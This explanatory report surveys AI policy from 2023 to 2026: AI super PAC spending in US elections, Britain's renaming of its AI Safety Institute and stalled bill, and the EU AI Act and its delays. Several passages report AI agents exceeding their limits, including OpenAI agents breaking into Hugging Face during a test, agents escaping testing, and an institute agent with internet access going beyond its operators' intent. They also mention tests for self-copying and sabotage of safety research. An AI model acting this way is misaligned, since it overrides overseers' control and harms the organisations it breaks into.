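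Andreessen and Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna jointly gave $25 million, and the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway also contributed, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Together, Andreessen and Horowitz donated $116 million across all causes, most of it for Republicans, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

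A rival network, Public First, supports stricter rules. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) names Dario Amodei as a $1 million donor. Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on the condition that none of the money be spent on elections.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in New York in June 2026. Leading the Future opposed Bores, who lost to Micah Lasher, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. The table gives the figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

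| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spending on the Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's success rate is a poor measure of its influence, because it mostly backed candidates in safe seats. Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future's network and a closely linked group then spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race. Her Democratic opponent, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline", won the seat.

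Some winning candidates may also disappoint their backers. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who has publicly supported state AI regulation. Public First helped Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's AI law, win seats in Congress.

The group also lost donors over the campaign. Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected to the attack on Bores. Conway, its only named Democratic funder, distanced himself in October and said he would not give again. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) relays findings that the group had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, a practice that a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules.

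Leading the Future can still achieve a lot by blocking bills. Its spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats may need four Republicans. But the investors also need 60 votes for preemption, and the main bills that offer it, the FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft, would also let the government stop dangerous models.

### What they said after the break-ins of July 2026

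Sacks left his White House post in March 2026, when his term as a temporary government employee ran out. He now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, on which Andreessen also sits, and is an outside adviser to the Super Intelligence Force, according to Infobae's *Donald Trump confirmó al jefe de inteligencia nacional como el nuevo zar* (2026).

After the break-ins, Amodei and Altman called in September for slower frontier development. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that Sacks told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Sacks had a point that a company can slow its own work without a new law, but it would risk being overtaken by companies that did not slow down, so Amodei wanted rules that also covered unwilling rivals.

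Sacks was more alarmed by the Democrats' election victory. On *All-In* in November, he predicted a federal department that would approve every frontier model and use that power to suppress unwelcome opinions. He said the result would be "a surveillance and censorship state", according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). A power to block models could be abused this way, though the bills now before Congress concern catastrophic harm and security.

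Leading the Future softened its language but kept the same demands. Its co-strategist Zac Moffatt spoke of "responsible policies that protect workers, families, and communities" when announcing $2 million for Republican Senate candidates in September, as quoted in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. The group still wants preemption and plans to spend again in 2028, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

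### Startups, incumbents and China

The investors' main argument is that rules entrench large firms. If compliance cost $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.05% of its revenue on it, while a startup with revenue of $10 million would spend half. In its advice on the AI Action Plan, a16z said investors had funded more than 5,000 American AI startups between 2013 and 2023, and that all the recent cutting-edge products came from startups. It warned that the United States could lose its lead, particularly to China, if rules favoured larger companies.

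Critics doubt that the investors' real concern is small companies. Masnick notes that Andreessen has sat on Meta's board for years. Tech Policy Press' *The Little Tech Agenda is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* mocks the investors for denouncing large companies while demanding the freedom to sell startups to them. These criticisms are fair, but like Andreessen's remark about bootleggers, they concern motives. A more serious reply is that lawmakers can exempt small companies, as SB 1047 did, and that a developer able to spend $100 million on one training run can probably afford an auditor.

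The investors answer that regulators could later lower such thresholds, and that developers cannot control an open model after publishing it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, replies that no law can deal with catastrophic risks while guaranteeing that anyone may publish any open model. If a model could help someone attack a hospital's computers, the government must either be able to stop its publication or accept the danger.

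a16z's *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* proposes regulating harmful uses of AI instead of its development. A criminal who used a chatbot to defraud pensioners would face prosecution for fraud, but nobody would have to inspect the chatbot beforehand. This approach works well when the harm is limited and a person is clearly to blame. It would have helped less with the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents acted on their own during a test and no customer misused a product.

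The argument about China is strongest against a long American halt that Beijing doesn't join. It is much weaker against audits or incident reports, which take little time compared with training a model. In 2025 Sacks also defended selling Nvidia chips to China, arguing that Chinese developers would otherwise turn to Huawei. People who most fear Chinese dominance have reason to be uneasy about those sales.

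### A change of party

Andreessen's views on AI regulation stayed the same when his party preference changed. He had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016. He opposed AI safety rules in June 2023, thirteen months before he endorsed Trump, and his super PAC was still fighting them in November 2026. Cryptocurrency and tax explain his switch to Trump at least as well as AI does, because both featured prominently in his reasons for the endorsement and directly affected his firm's profits. Horowitz was less partisan than the endorsement suggests. In October 2024 he announced a donation to Kamala Harris, a personal friend, while the firm kept its policy positions.

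In June 2026, Trump's Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models, which tested whether Sacks opposed government control of AI under either party. He defended the administration the next day, saying "the ball is in Anthropic's court", Freedom Bunker reports. He may have considered the restriction a narrow matter of national security, but he kept warning that Democrats would take models off the market, as the administration had just done.

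Other investors shared some of these interests without changing party. Reid Hoffman, Vinod Khosla and Ron Conway all backed Harris in 2024, but Khosla had criticised SB 1047 and Conway helped fund Leading the Future. Not every investor in AI companies opposed regulation. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in both DeepMind and Anthropic, signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause.

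## The United Kingdom: from AI safety to AI security

In May 2023, Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis in Downing Street. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Sunak recalled them saying AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace "surprising even to them". In June he said that Britain should be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation", and he wanted the country to host the talks that would produce the rules.

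Sunak's government left AI to existing regulators. He offered diplomacy and public money for testing rather than new domestic laws, and argued in October 2023 that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

### The Bletchley summit

On 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The UK government (2023) stressed that the United States and China were among them. The signatories recognised that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm if people deliberately misused them or developers failed to control them. They also affirmed that the companies building such models have "a particularly strong responsibility" for their safety.

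The signatories promised to study the risks together, develop their own policies and meet again. None took on a legal duty, which made it easier for the United States and China to sign the same text. *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, an early commentary, gave the wording perhaps a B+, noting that it did not mention an AI takeover, and found the list of countries more impressive.

The next day a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before release. Britain had just launched its AI Safety Institute to do this work. The institute grew out of a taskforce with £100 million in initial funding. It could not require companies to hand over their models, so it depended on their cooperation. A minister told Parliament that Britain had also urged companies to publish their safety policies before the summit.

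### Labour's promise

In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, the Labour Party promised more than Sunak had, including binding regulation of the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. In November, Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, said a law would turn companies' voluntary commitments into legal duties and make the institute independent of ministers.

Sixteen companies had made the most important of those commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to set limits on acceptable risk, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. The promise was not legally binding, so a company that broke it would suffer some embarrassment but no legal penalty. In early 2025 the government was still telling Parliament that it would pass "highly targeted legislation" to build on the Seoul commitments and strengthen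 the institute.

### January and February 2025

Kyle presented the AI Opportunities Action Plan to the House of Commons on 13 January 2025, linking it to economic growth and better public services (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 13th January 2025*, 2025). Matt Clifford, who wrote the plan, had helped Sunak prepare the Bletchley summit. He recommended far more public computing power and special zones for data centres, but he also recommended continuing to support the safety institute.

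On 11 February, Britain and the United States declined to sign the Paris summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which about 60 countries and organisations supported. A government spokesperson said ministers agreed with much of the text but thought it offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington.

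The complaint about security was reasonable, and Anthropic also thought the summit had neglected security risks. The complaint about global governance was less convincing, because Britain had called the Bletchley Declaration a landmark even though it was just as vague about who should do what.

Three days later, at the Munich Security Conference, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would still study chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and a new team would work with the Home Office to investigate criminal misuse. In the same announcement, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change".

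At the Munich Security Conference, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and promised that testing would not be a barrier to market access. But he also said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". Vance had mocked that concern in Paris three days earlier.

Ten days after the speech, Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that other parts of his department would deal with bias, while the institute would consider dangers from the models themselves and from people who misused them. He told Parliament the same day that the new name reflected priorities the team "have always focused on", according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025).

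### What changed at the institute

Kyle's claim of continuity was mostly right, because the institute had little work on bias to give up. Its founding plan of 2023 listed bias and discrimination among the subjects it would test for, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But its first results on five language models, published in May 2024, covered chemistry and biology, cyberattacks, autonomous agents and the strength of safeguards, but not bias.

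| Area | Before February 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Listed in the founding plan | Left to other parts of government |
| Crime | Part of the work on misuse | Separate team with the Home Office |
| Loss of control | Listed in the founding plan | Kept and expanded |
| Main research grants | £8.5 million fund for protecting society and infrastructure | £27 million fund for alignment, including partners' money |

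TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* predicted that the institute would concentrate on cybersecurity and pay less attention to misinformation and AI's effects on society. Some of its later work fits that prediction. By spring 2026 the institute had evaluated the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completed one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ, according to the AI Security Institute.

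But alignment, the subject most closely associated with the old name, received more money after the name changed. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced that its Alignment Project had chosen its first 60 research projects. The institute had published tests in April 2025 of the skills a model would need to copy itself without permission, and a year later it was testing whether models would sabotage AI safety research. Its spring publications also include work on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, which has little to do with espionage or crime. The institute still describes its field as "AI safety and security research".

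The government also increased the institute's budget by £120 million in October 2026, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute's annual budget was already about eight times that of its American counterpart, which had about $10 million, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

### The missing bill

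Labour's promised law never reached Parliament. Ministers had planned to publish proposals by the end of 2024. On 24 February 2025 the Guardian reported, citing Labour sources, that ministers had delayed the bill partly to stay close to the Trump administration. That summer Kyle spoke of a broader bill, also covering copyright, in a later session.

By February 2026 the government's emphasis had shifted. Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, told Parliament that regulators should deal with the "vast majority" of AI systems at the point of use (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). On its own, this was consistent with the manifesto, which concerned only a handful of companies. But Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that when peers asked about AI legislation that July, a minister pointed them to a "regulation for growth Bill". The government had already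 met its commitments on 38 of the 50 actions in the Opportunities Action Plan by January, according to its progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026).

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face break-in. He gave Narayan a seat in Cabinet meetings as AI minister. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament on 7 September about that summer's incidents, including one at the AI Security Institute. The institute had given an agent internet access for a test, and the agent went beyond what its operators intended. The institute stopped the relevant work, investigated and published its findings.

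Narayan listed £115 million for two programmes, on biosecurity and on responding to incidents involving AI agents, but no bill on frontier AI. He argued that existing security measures and proper monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents. That may be true, but it is also a reason to require developers to use those measures. The main legislation he mentioned, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, is mostly about protecting essential services from attack. Narayan noted that the organisations the agents broke into had met their countries' cybersecurity standards.

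The government also declined to support Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence, though it was exploring narrower measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, asked for a treaty on the safe development of superintelligence. The Cabinet Office replied that Britain had the world's best-funded security institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

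On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses of Parliament, called for an AI bill and a new regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Unlike Labour's manifesto promise, the report is mainly about people whom AI harms now, such as women depicted in fake sexual images and workers whom software wrongly flags for discipline. The committee wants to ban the most dangerous uses of AI and stop developers from passing liability to their customers. Its proposals would restore to AI policy the concern with discrimination that Kyle had removed from the institute's remit. The government made no commitments by the deadline for its response, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

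Narayan told MPs on 23 September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan (2026)). At the Labour conference soon afterwards, he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He claimed that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the data centres and its copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there.

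*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that lawyers disagreed. John Buyers of the firm CMS said that Narayan was overstating the law, because copyright owners can sue a developer who trains on their work without permission, but the developer has probably not committed a crime. A company could also buy licences or train its model abroad. Getty Images dropped its claim that Stability AI had unlawfully trained an image model in Britain, because it had no evidence that the training took place there. Copyright law can make a model more expensive to train in Britain, but it doesn't affect whether the model is dangerous.

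On 12 October Narayan sounded more willing to legislate. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), and he told companies not to release systems they could not control. The government planned only to consider using the cyber bill and related rules to cover loss of control and the reporting of near misses, but this came closer to regulating frontier AI than anything in the September statement.

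In November the House of Commons business committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. It found that companies used different safety thresholds and judged for themselves whether their models met them. Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that the committee wants a regulator with the power to pause risky training and block releases. Under its plan, the institute would supply technical evidence and ministers would decide how much risk to accept. The plan would go further than turning the Seoul commitments into law, because companies would no longer set their own limits.

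### Burnham and the G20

On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a "tipping point". He cited a letter from the institute's directors (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The directors believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that they also warned there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work for much more capable systems.

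Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI that November. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced the plan. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
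- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 summit in December.

Burnham's position is close to Sunak's in 2023. He telephoned Amodei and Hassabis that weekend and planned to speak to Altman, the same three men Sunak had invited to Downing Street. Like Sunak, he wants an international agreement while asking companies at home to cooperate voluntarily. His aims are more specific than those at Bletchley, especially on incident reports and independent checks, but the other G20 members would have to accept them. Because the United States opposes new international bodies, Burnham's best chance may be a set of standards that national institutes can apply on their own.

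### Washington, growth and national security

Trump's return to office probably influenced Britain's decisions of February 2025. The Paris refusal and the institute's new name both came within four weeks of his inauguration, when Starmer was about to visit Washington to seek a technology deal. The institute also gave up work on bias and freedom of speech, subjects on which American conservatives accused AI safety officials of censorship. The American institute changed its name almost four months after the British one, so Britain was not copying it, but may have anticipated what the new administration would like.

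American influence does not explain why the institute kept researching loss of control and put more money into alignment. Britain has also looked for partners besides the United States. In April 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said it would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)).

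Starmer's government was already seeking growth before Trump's election, and commissioned the Opportunities Action Plan in July 2024. It later announced a partnership with Anthropic alongside the institute's new name. Growth also explains why ministers kept spending on testing while they put off the law. Companies lose little by cooperating with a taxpayer-funded laboratory that checks models, but a binding law might persuade them to invest elsewhere. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents security spending as a way to give investors confidence to build in Britain.

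Critics suspect that ministers listened too closely to the industry. A witness told a UK parliamentary committee that the government's public position was "uncritical and deregulatory". In 2026 the House of Commons science committee objected to Clifford taking what it called a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of a public research agency. He took the Anthropic job long after writing the plan, so it is weak evidence about his motives in 2025.

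The institute did narrow its focus towards crime and national security, which explains the new team and some of the language, but much less of the research. The delay to the bill mattered more than the change of name. The institute can still test models for loss of control, but it cannot stop a company from releasing a model it finds dangerous.

Changes of personnel explain little of the 2025 shift, since Starmer and Kyle delayed binding rules that they themselves had promised. The revival of safety diplomacy in 2026 is harder to explain, because Burnham took office just as the break-ins became known. Narayan, who served under both prime ministers, also became more willing to legislate. This is consistent with the break-ins having changed ministers' minds, although he may simply have followed his new leader.

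## France and the European Union: from regulation to competitiveness

The European Union regulated frontier models through its AI Act, while Britain kept postponing a similar law. The European Commission proposes EU laws, and the elected Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, negotiate and adopt them. France had campaigned for international cooperation on AI since 2018, but in late 2023 it tried to keep binding duties on frontier models out of the Act. The Commission later began to cut back its digital rules to improve competitiveness, but left those duties in place.

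### Macron's early proposals

President Emmanuel Macron wanted France to compete in AI from the beginning. On 29 March 2018 he announced a national AI strategy and promised €1.5 billion for it. Digital Watch's *French president launches national AI strategy* lists plans to support research, share more public data, and introduce rules that would let companies experiment, for example with self-driving vehicles.

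In June 2018 Emmanuel Macron and Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, promised an international study group on inclusive and ethical AI. The Canadian research organisation CIFAR welcomed it in *Canada and France make historic commitment to inclusive and ethical AI* (2018). The two governments wanted a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments. American officials resisted, and the looser Global Partnership on AI began instead in June 2020, with 15 founding members and a secretariat at the OECD in Paris. Its experts could advise governments but not bind them.

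France continued this kind of diplomacy with a declaration in which Macron and Trudeau described their approach as "risk-aware, human-centred and innovation-friendly" (Government of Canada, 2024). France did not propose an inspectorate or a limit on AI development at any point in these years.

### The paper of November 2023

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft sorted uses of AI by risk, so software for screening job applicants would face strict rules and a spam filter almost none. The draft did not settle how to regulate foundation models, large models that many companies build into their products. France at first accepted some duties for such models. While it chaired the Council in early 2022, it proposed extending several of the high-risk rules to general-purpose systems, and that December it agreed to a similar common position with the other governments. In June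 2023 Parliament voted for further duties, including one requiring developers to assess and reduce risks before release.

France, Germany and Italy objected as negotiators were moving towards stricter rules for the most powerful models. In a joint paper, they called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and opposed what they considered untested norms, according to Table.Media's *Berlin, Paris and Rome only want self-commitment for foundation models* (2023). They argued that the Act should regulate "the application of AI and not the technology as such", as quoted by TechInformed. The investors at a16z make the same distinction when lobbying Washington.

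Under the code, developers would publish technical sheets describing each model, its intended uses and the results of bias studies, and a European body would draw up guidelines (Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*). The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* reports that the code would bind the companies that signed it, but without penalties at first. Governments could add penalties later if companies broke the code. The three governments did not ask for an exemption for small European developers, because they feared that customers would trust a model less if its maker had fewer obligations.

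Their argument works for an ordinary model in a risky product, such as a text generator that a bank uses to refuse loans. It is weaker where the danger comes from the model itself, because a company that builds a product on someone else's model usually can't see how the developer trained it, and can't repair it.

### Mistral and Cédric O

Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) called the paper a U-turn under pressure from domestic AI companies, and warned that it could cause the whole law to fail. The main companies were Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France. Three former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta had founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023, and it raised €105 million within weeks, before it had a product.

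Cédric O, France's digital minister until May 2022, became an adviser to and shareholder in Mistral. In June 2023 he helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 European executives warned that Parliament's draft would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. That autumn, while he was on a committee advising the French government on generative AI, he said the law could kill Mistral. The French press reported that a stake he had bought for less than €200 was worth about €23 million by December. Critics accused him of a conflict of interest, which he denied.

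Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said the company did not oppose all regulation. He wanted the law to hold the makers of products responsible, and expected them to demand reliable models from their suppliers. This was close to the governments' argument, and would place the legal burden on Mistral's customers.

The case for protecting a European champion looked weaker in February 2024, weeks after governments had approved the final text. Mistral released its best model without open weights and announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million in the company. Several members of Parliament complained that they had made concessions for the sake of an independent European company. However, the investment was small, and Mistral needed another company's data centres.

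### What the AI Act requires

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 that kept binding duties for foundation models, which the Act calls general-purpose models. Macron complained that Europe would regulate things it no longer produced or invented. But France accepted the text in February 2024, and the law entered into force that August.

Every developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the dangers they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

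The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Engineers estimate the number of operations by multiplying the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) by the tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data, and by six. For each parameter and token, training takes about two operations to make a prediction and four to calculate how to adjust the parameter.

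A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters and the same data takes 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is well above it. The threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's order and California's SB 1047, so it would cover a model like the largest one Meta published in 2024.

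A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model is not especially capable. The Commission can also designate a smaller model that it considers dangerous. This partly addresses Governor Newsom's objection to SB 1047.

| | Three-country paper, 2023 | AI Act as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies that sign a code | All developers of general-purpose models on the EU market |
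| Information | Technical sheets | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| Most powerful models | No extra legal duties | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
| Penalties | None at first | Fines |

France lost the main argument but won a partial exemption from the documentation duty for developers of open models, such as Mistral, unless their model poses systemic risk. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts finished in July 2025. Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, while Meta refused. The three governments had wanted a code that wasn't backed by law, but companies that don't sign this one must still meet the same duties under the Act.

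### The Draghi report

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, asked Mario Draghi in September 2023 to study why Europe's economy was falling behind. Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank and prime minister of Italy, published *The Future of European Competitiveness* a year later. He found that the gap between American and EU output, measured in constant prices, had widened from about 15% in 2002 to 30% in 2023, and he blamed most of it on Europe's lower productivity. Only four of the world's top 50 technology companies were European. Since 2017, about 70% of foundation models had come from the United States.

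Draghi called for extra investment of €750–800 billion a year, or 4.4–4.7% of the EU's output, compared with 1–2% under the Marshall Plan, which helped rebuild Western Europe after the Second World War. He counted about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and complained that overlapping rules held back young companies.

Draghi's report supports the case for simpler rules, but gives little evidence that the AI Act had done any damage. The Act had been in force for five weeks when he published the report, and companies did not yet have to comply with any of it. He also blamed Europe's weak competitiveness on expensive energy, scarce risk capital and a market still split along national lines. In September 2025 he went further and asked the EU to pause the rules on high-risk systems until it better understood their drawbacks.

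### The Paris summit of February 2025

France and India co-chaired the third summit in the series that began at Bletchley, and France hosted it. Britain had called the first one the AI Safety Summit, but France named its own the AI Action Summit and gave it five subjects: AI in the public interest, work, innovation and culture, trust, and international governance. Safety came mostly under trust.

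The participants' statement called for open, inclusive, ethical, safe and sustainable AI but set no limits on frontier models. The next day, the Canadian Prime Minister's Office (2025) listed 58 states as signatories, including China and India, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain did not sign. China's signature suggested that Beijing saw a chance to lead on AI governance, according to ICT4Peace's *The Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), but signing a text without obligations is weak evidence of that.

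The investment announcements attracted more attention than the statement. Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, much of it from private and foreign investors, including the United Arab Emirates. Von der Leyen announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion across the EU, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large data centres for training models. Macron also said Europe had to simplify its rules and get back in step with the rest of the world.

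Such pledges are hard to check against later spending. In 2026 the Commission spoke of more than €30 billion for up to seven gigafactories, while the Associated Press put the plan at about $11.4 billion, according to Fakti's *Macron*.

### The withdrawal of the liability directive

On the second day of the Paris summit, the Commission adopted a work programme that included plans to withdraw its AI Liability Directive. It had proposed the directive in 2022 to help people who sue over harm from AI. Suppose a company's software wrongly rejects a job applicant. To win damages, she would normally have to prove that the company's fault caused the rejection, which is difficult when she cannot see how the software works. Under the proposal, a court could have ordered the company to disclose evidence. If she showed that the company had broken a relevant duty of care, the court could have presumed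 that this breach caused the rejection.

The Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement between Parliament and governments. The MEP in charge of the file, Axel Voss, suspected industry lobbying. JD Vance attacked European regulation in Paris the same day, but the Commission had prepared its programme before he spoke. Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, denied that American pressure had prompted the cuts. Victims still have some protection, because the EU had already extended its law on defective products to software. That law mainly covers death, injury and damage to property or data, so it would do little for the job applicant.

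### The Digital Omnibus

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Mistral and Airbus, asked the Commission to suspend the AI Act for two years. A spokesman replied that there would be no pause. On 19 November the Commission proposed delaying a large part of the Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus.

The Commission wanted the high-risk duties to begin only once technical standards were ready, or by December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Parliament and governments failed to agree in April 2026 but reached a deal on 7 May after nine hours of talks (AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*). The deal made those deadlines the fixed start dates. The amending law came into force on 27 July (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), six days before most of the high-risk duties would have applied.

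| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit or policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
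| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The delay matters most to people subject to decisions made by software, such as rejected applicants or borrowers, who must wait another 16 months for the Act's protection. The new bans are strict by comparison. Companies that break them risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the day the bans took effect, the Commission used a separate law on online platforms to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about apps that "undress" people in photographs.

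The National Law Review warned companies not to treat the amendment as a broad pause. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the law also gives the AI Office, the Commission's regulator, a larger role in enforcement. The office now oversees AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines.

### Enforcement since August 2026

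The Commission can now evaluate a general-purpose model, restrict its sale in the EU and fine its developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Mistral expects at least €1 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, according to UNN's *Europe no longer wants to depend on the US and China*, so 3% would be about €30 million. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

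The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The other set, on safety, security and outside testing, went to companies including OpenAI and Anthropic (cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). A request is a preliminary step and does not mean that the Commission has found a breach. If the answers are inadequate, the office can itself examine a model.

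The break-ins of that summer exposed a gap in the law. Some lawyers say that the Act covers only models already on the market, and OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said that the office would not apply the rules during testing, but would do so once a model got out and affected the EU market, as at Hugging Face. Under the official's reading, a company could still develop a very dangerous model in California and use it internally without European supervision, as long as it did not escape. A court may have to decide whether that reading is right.

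Virkkunen suspected that some companies' warnings about their own products were partly marketing, but she said that "if a company says its system is very dangerous", it should not put that system on the market.

### Europe's answer to the calls for pacing

When Dario Amodei asked the industry to slow down in September 2026, the Commission's first reply was cautious. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the EU supported innovation and welcomed AI services that complied with its law (Ekonomist's *AB güvenlik standartlarından taviz vermiyor*). Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, pointed out that Europe had already written much of what Amodei wanted into law. That is fair for safety testing, but the AI Act does not limit how fast a company may advance.

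Von der Leyen went further on 16 September, telling Parliament that the chief executives of the most advanced companies wanted to "pace the frontier" and that Europe should be equally clear. She promised to invite the main laboratories to discuss how the EU could support their efforts, according to Business Standard's *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026). She announced no new law, and Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) reports that in the same speech she called for more European computing power and wider use of AI in factories, hospitals and defence.

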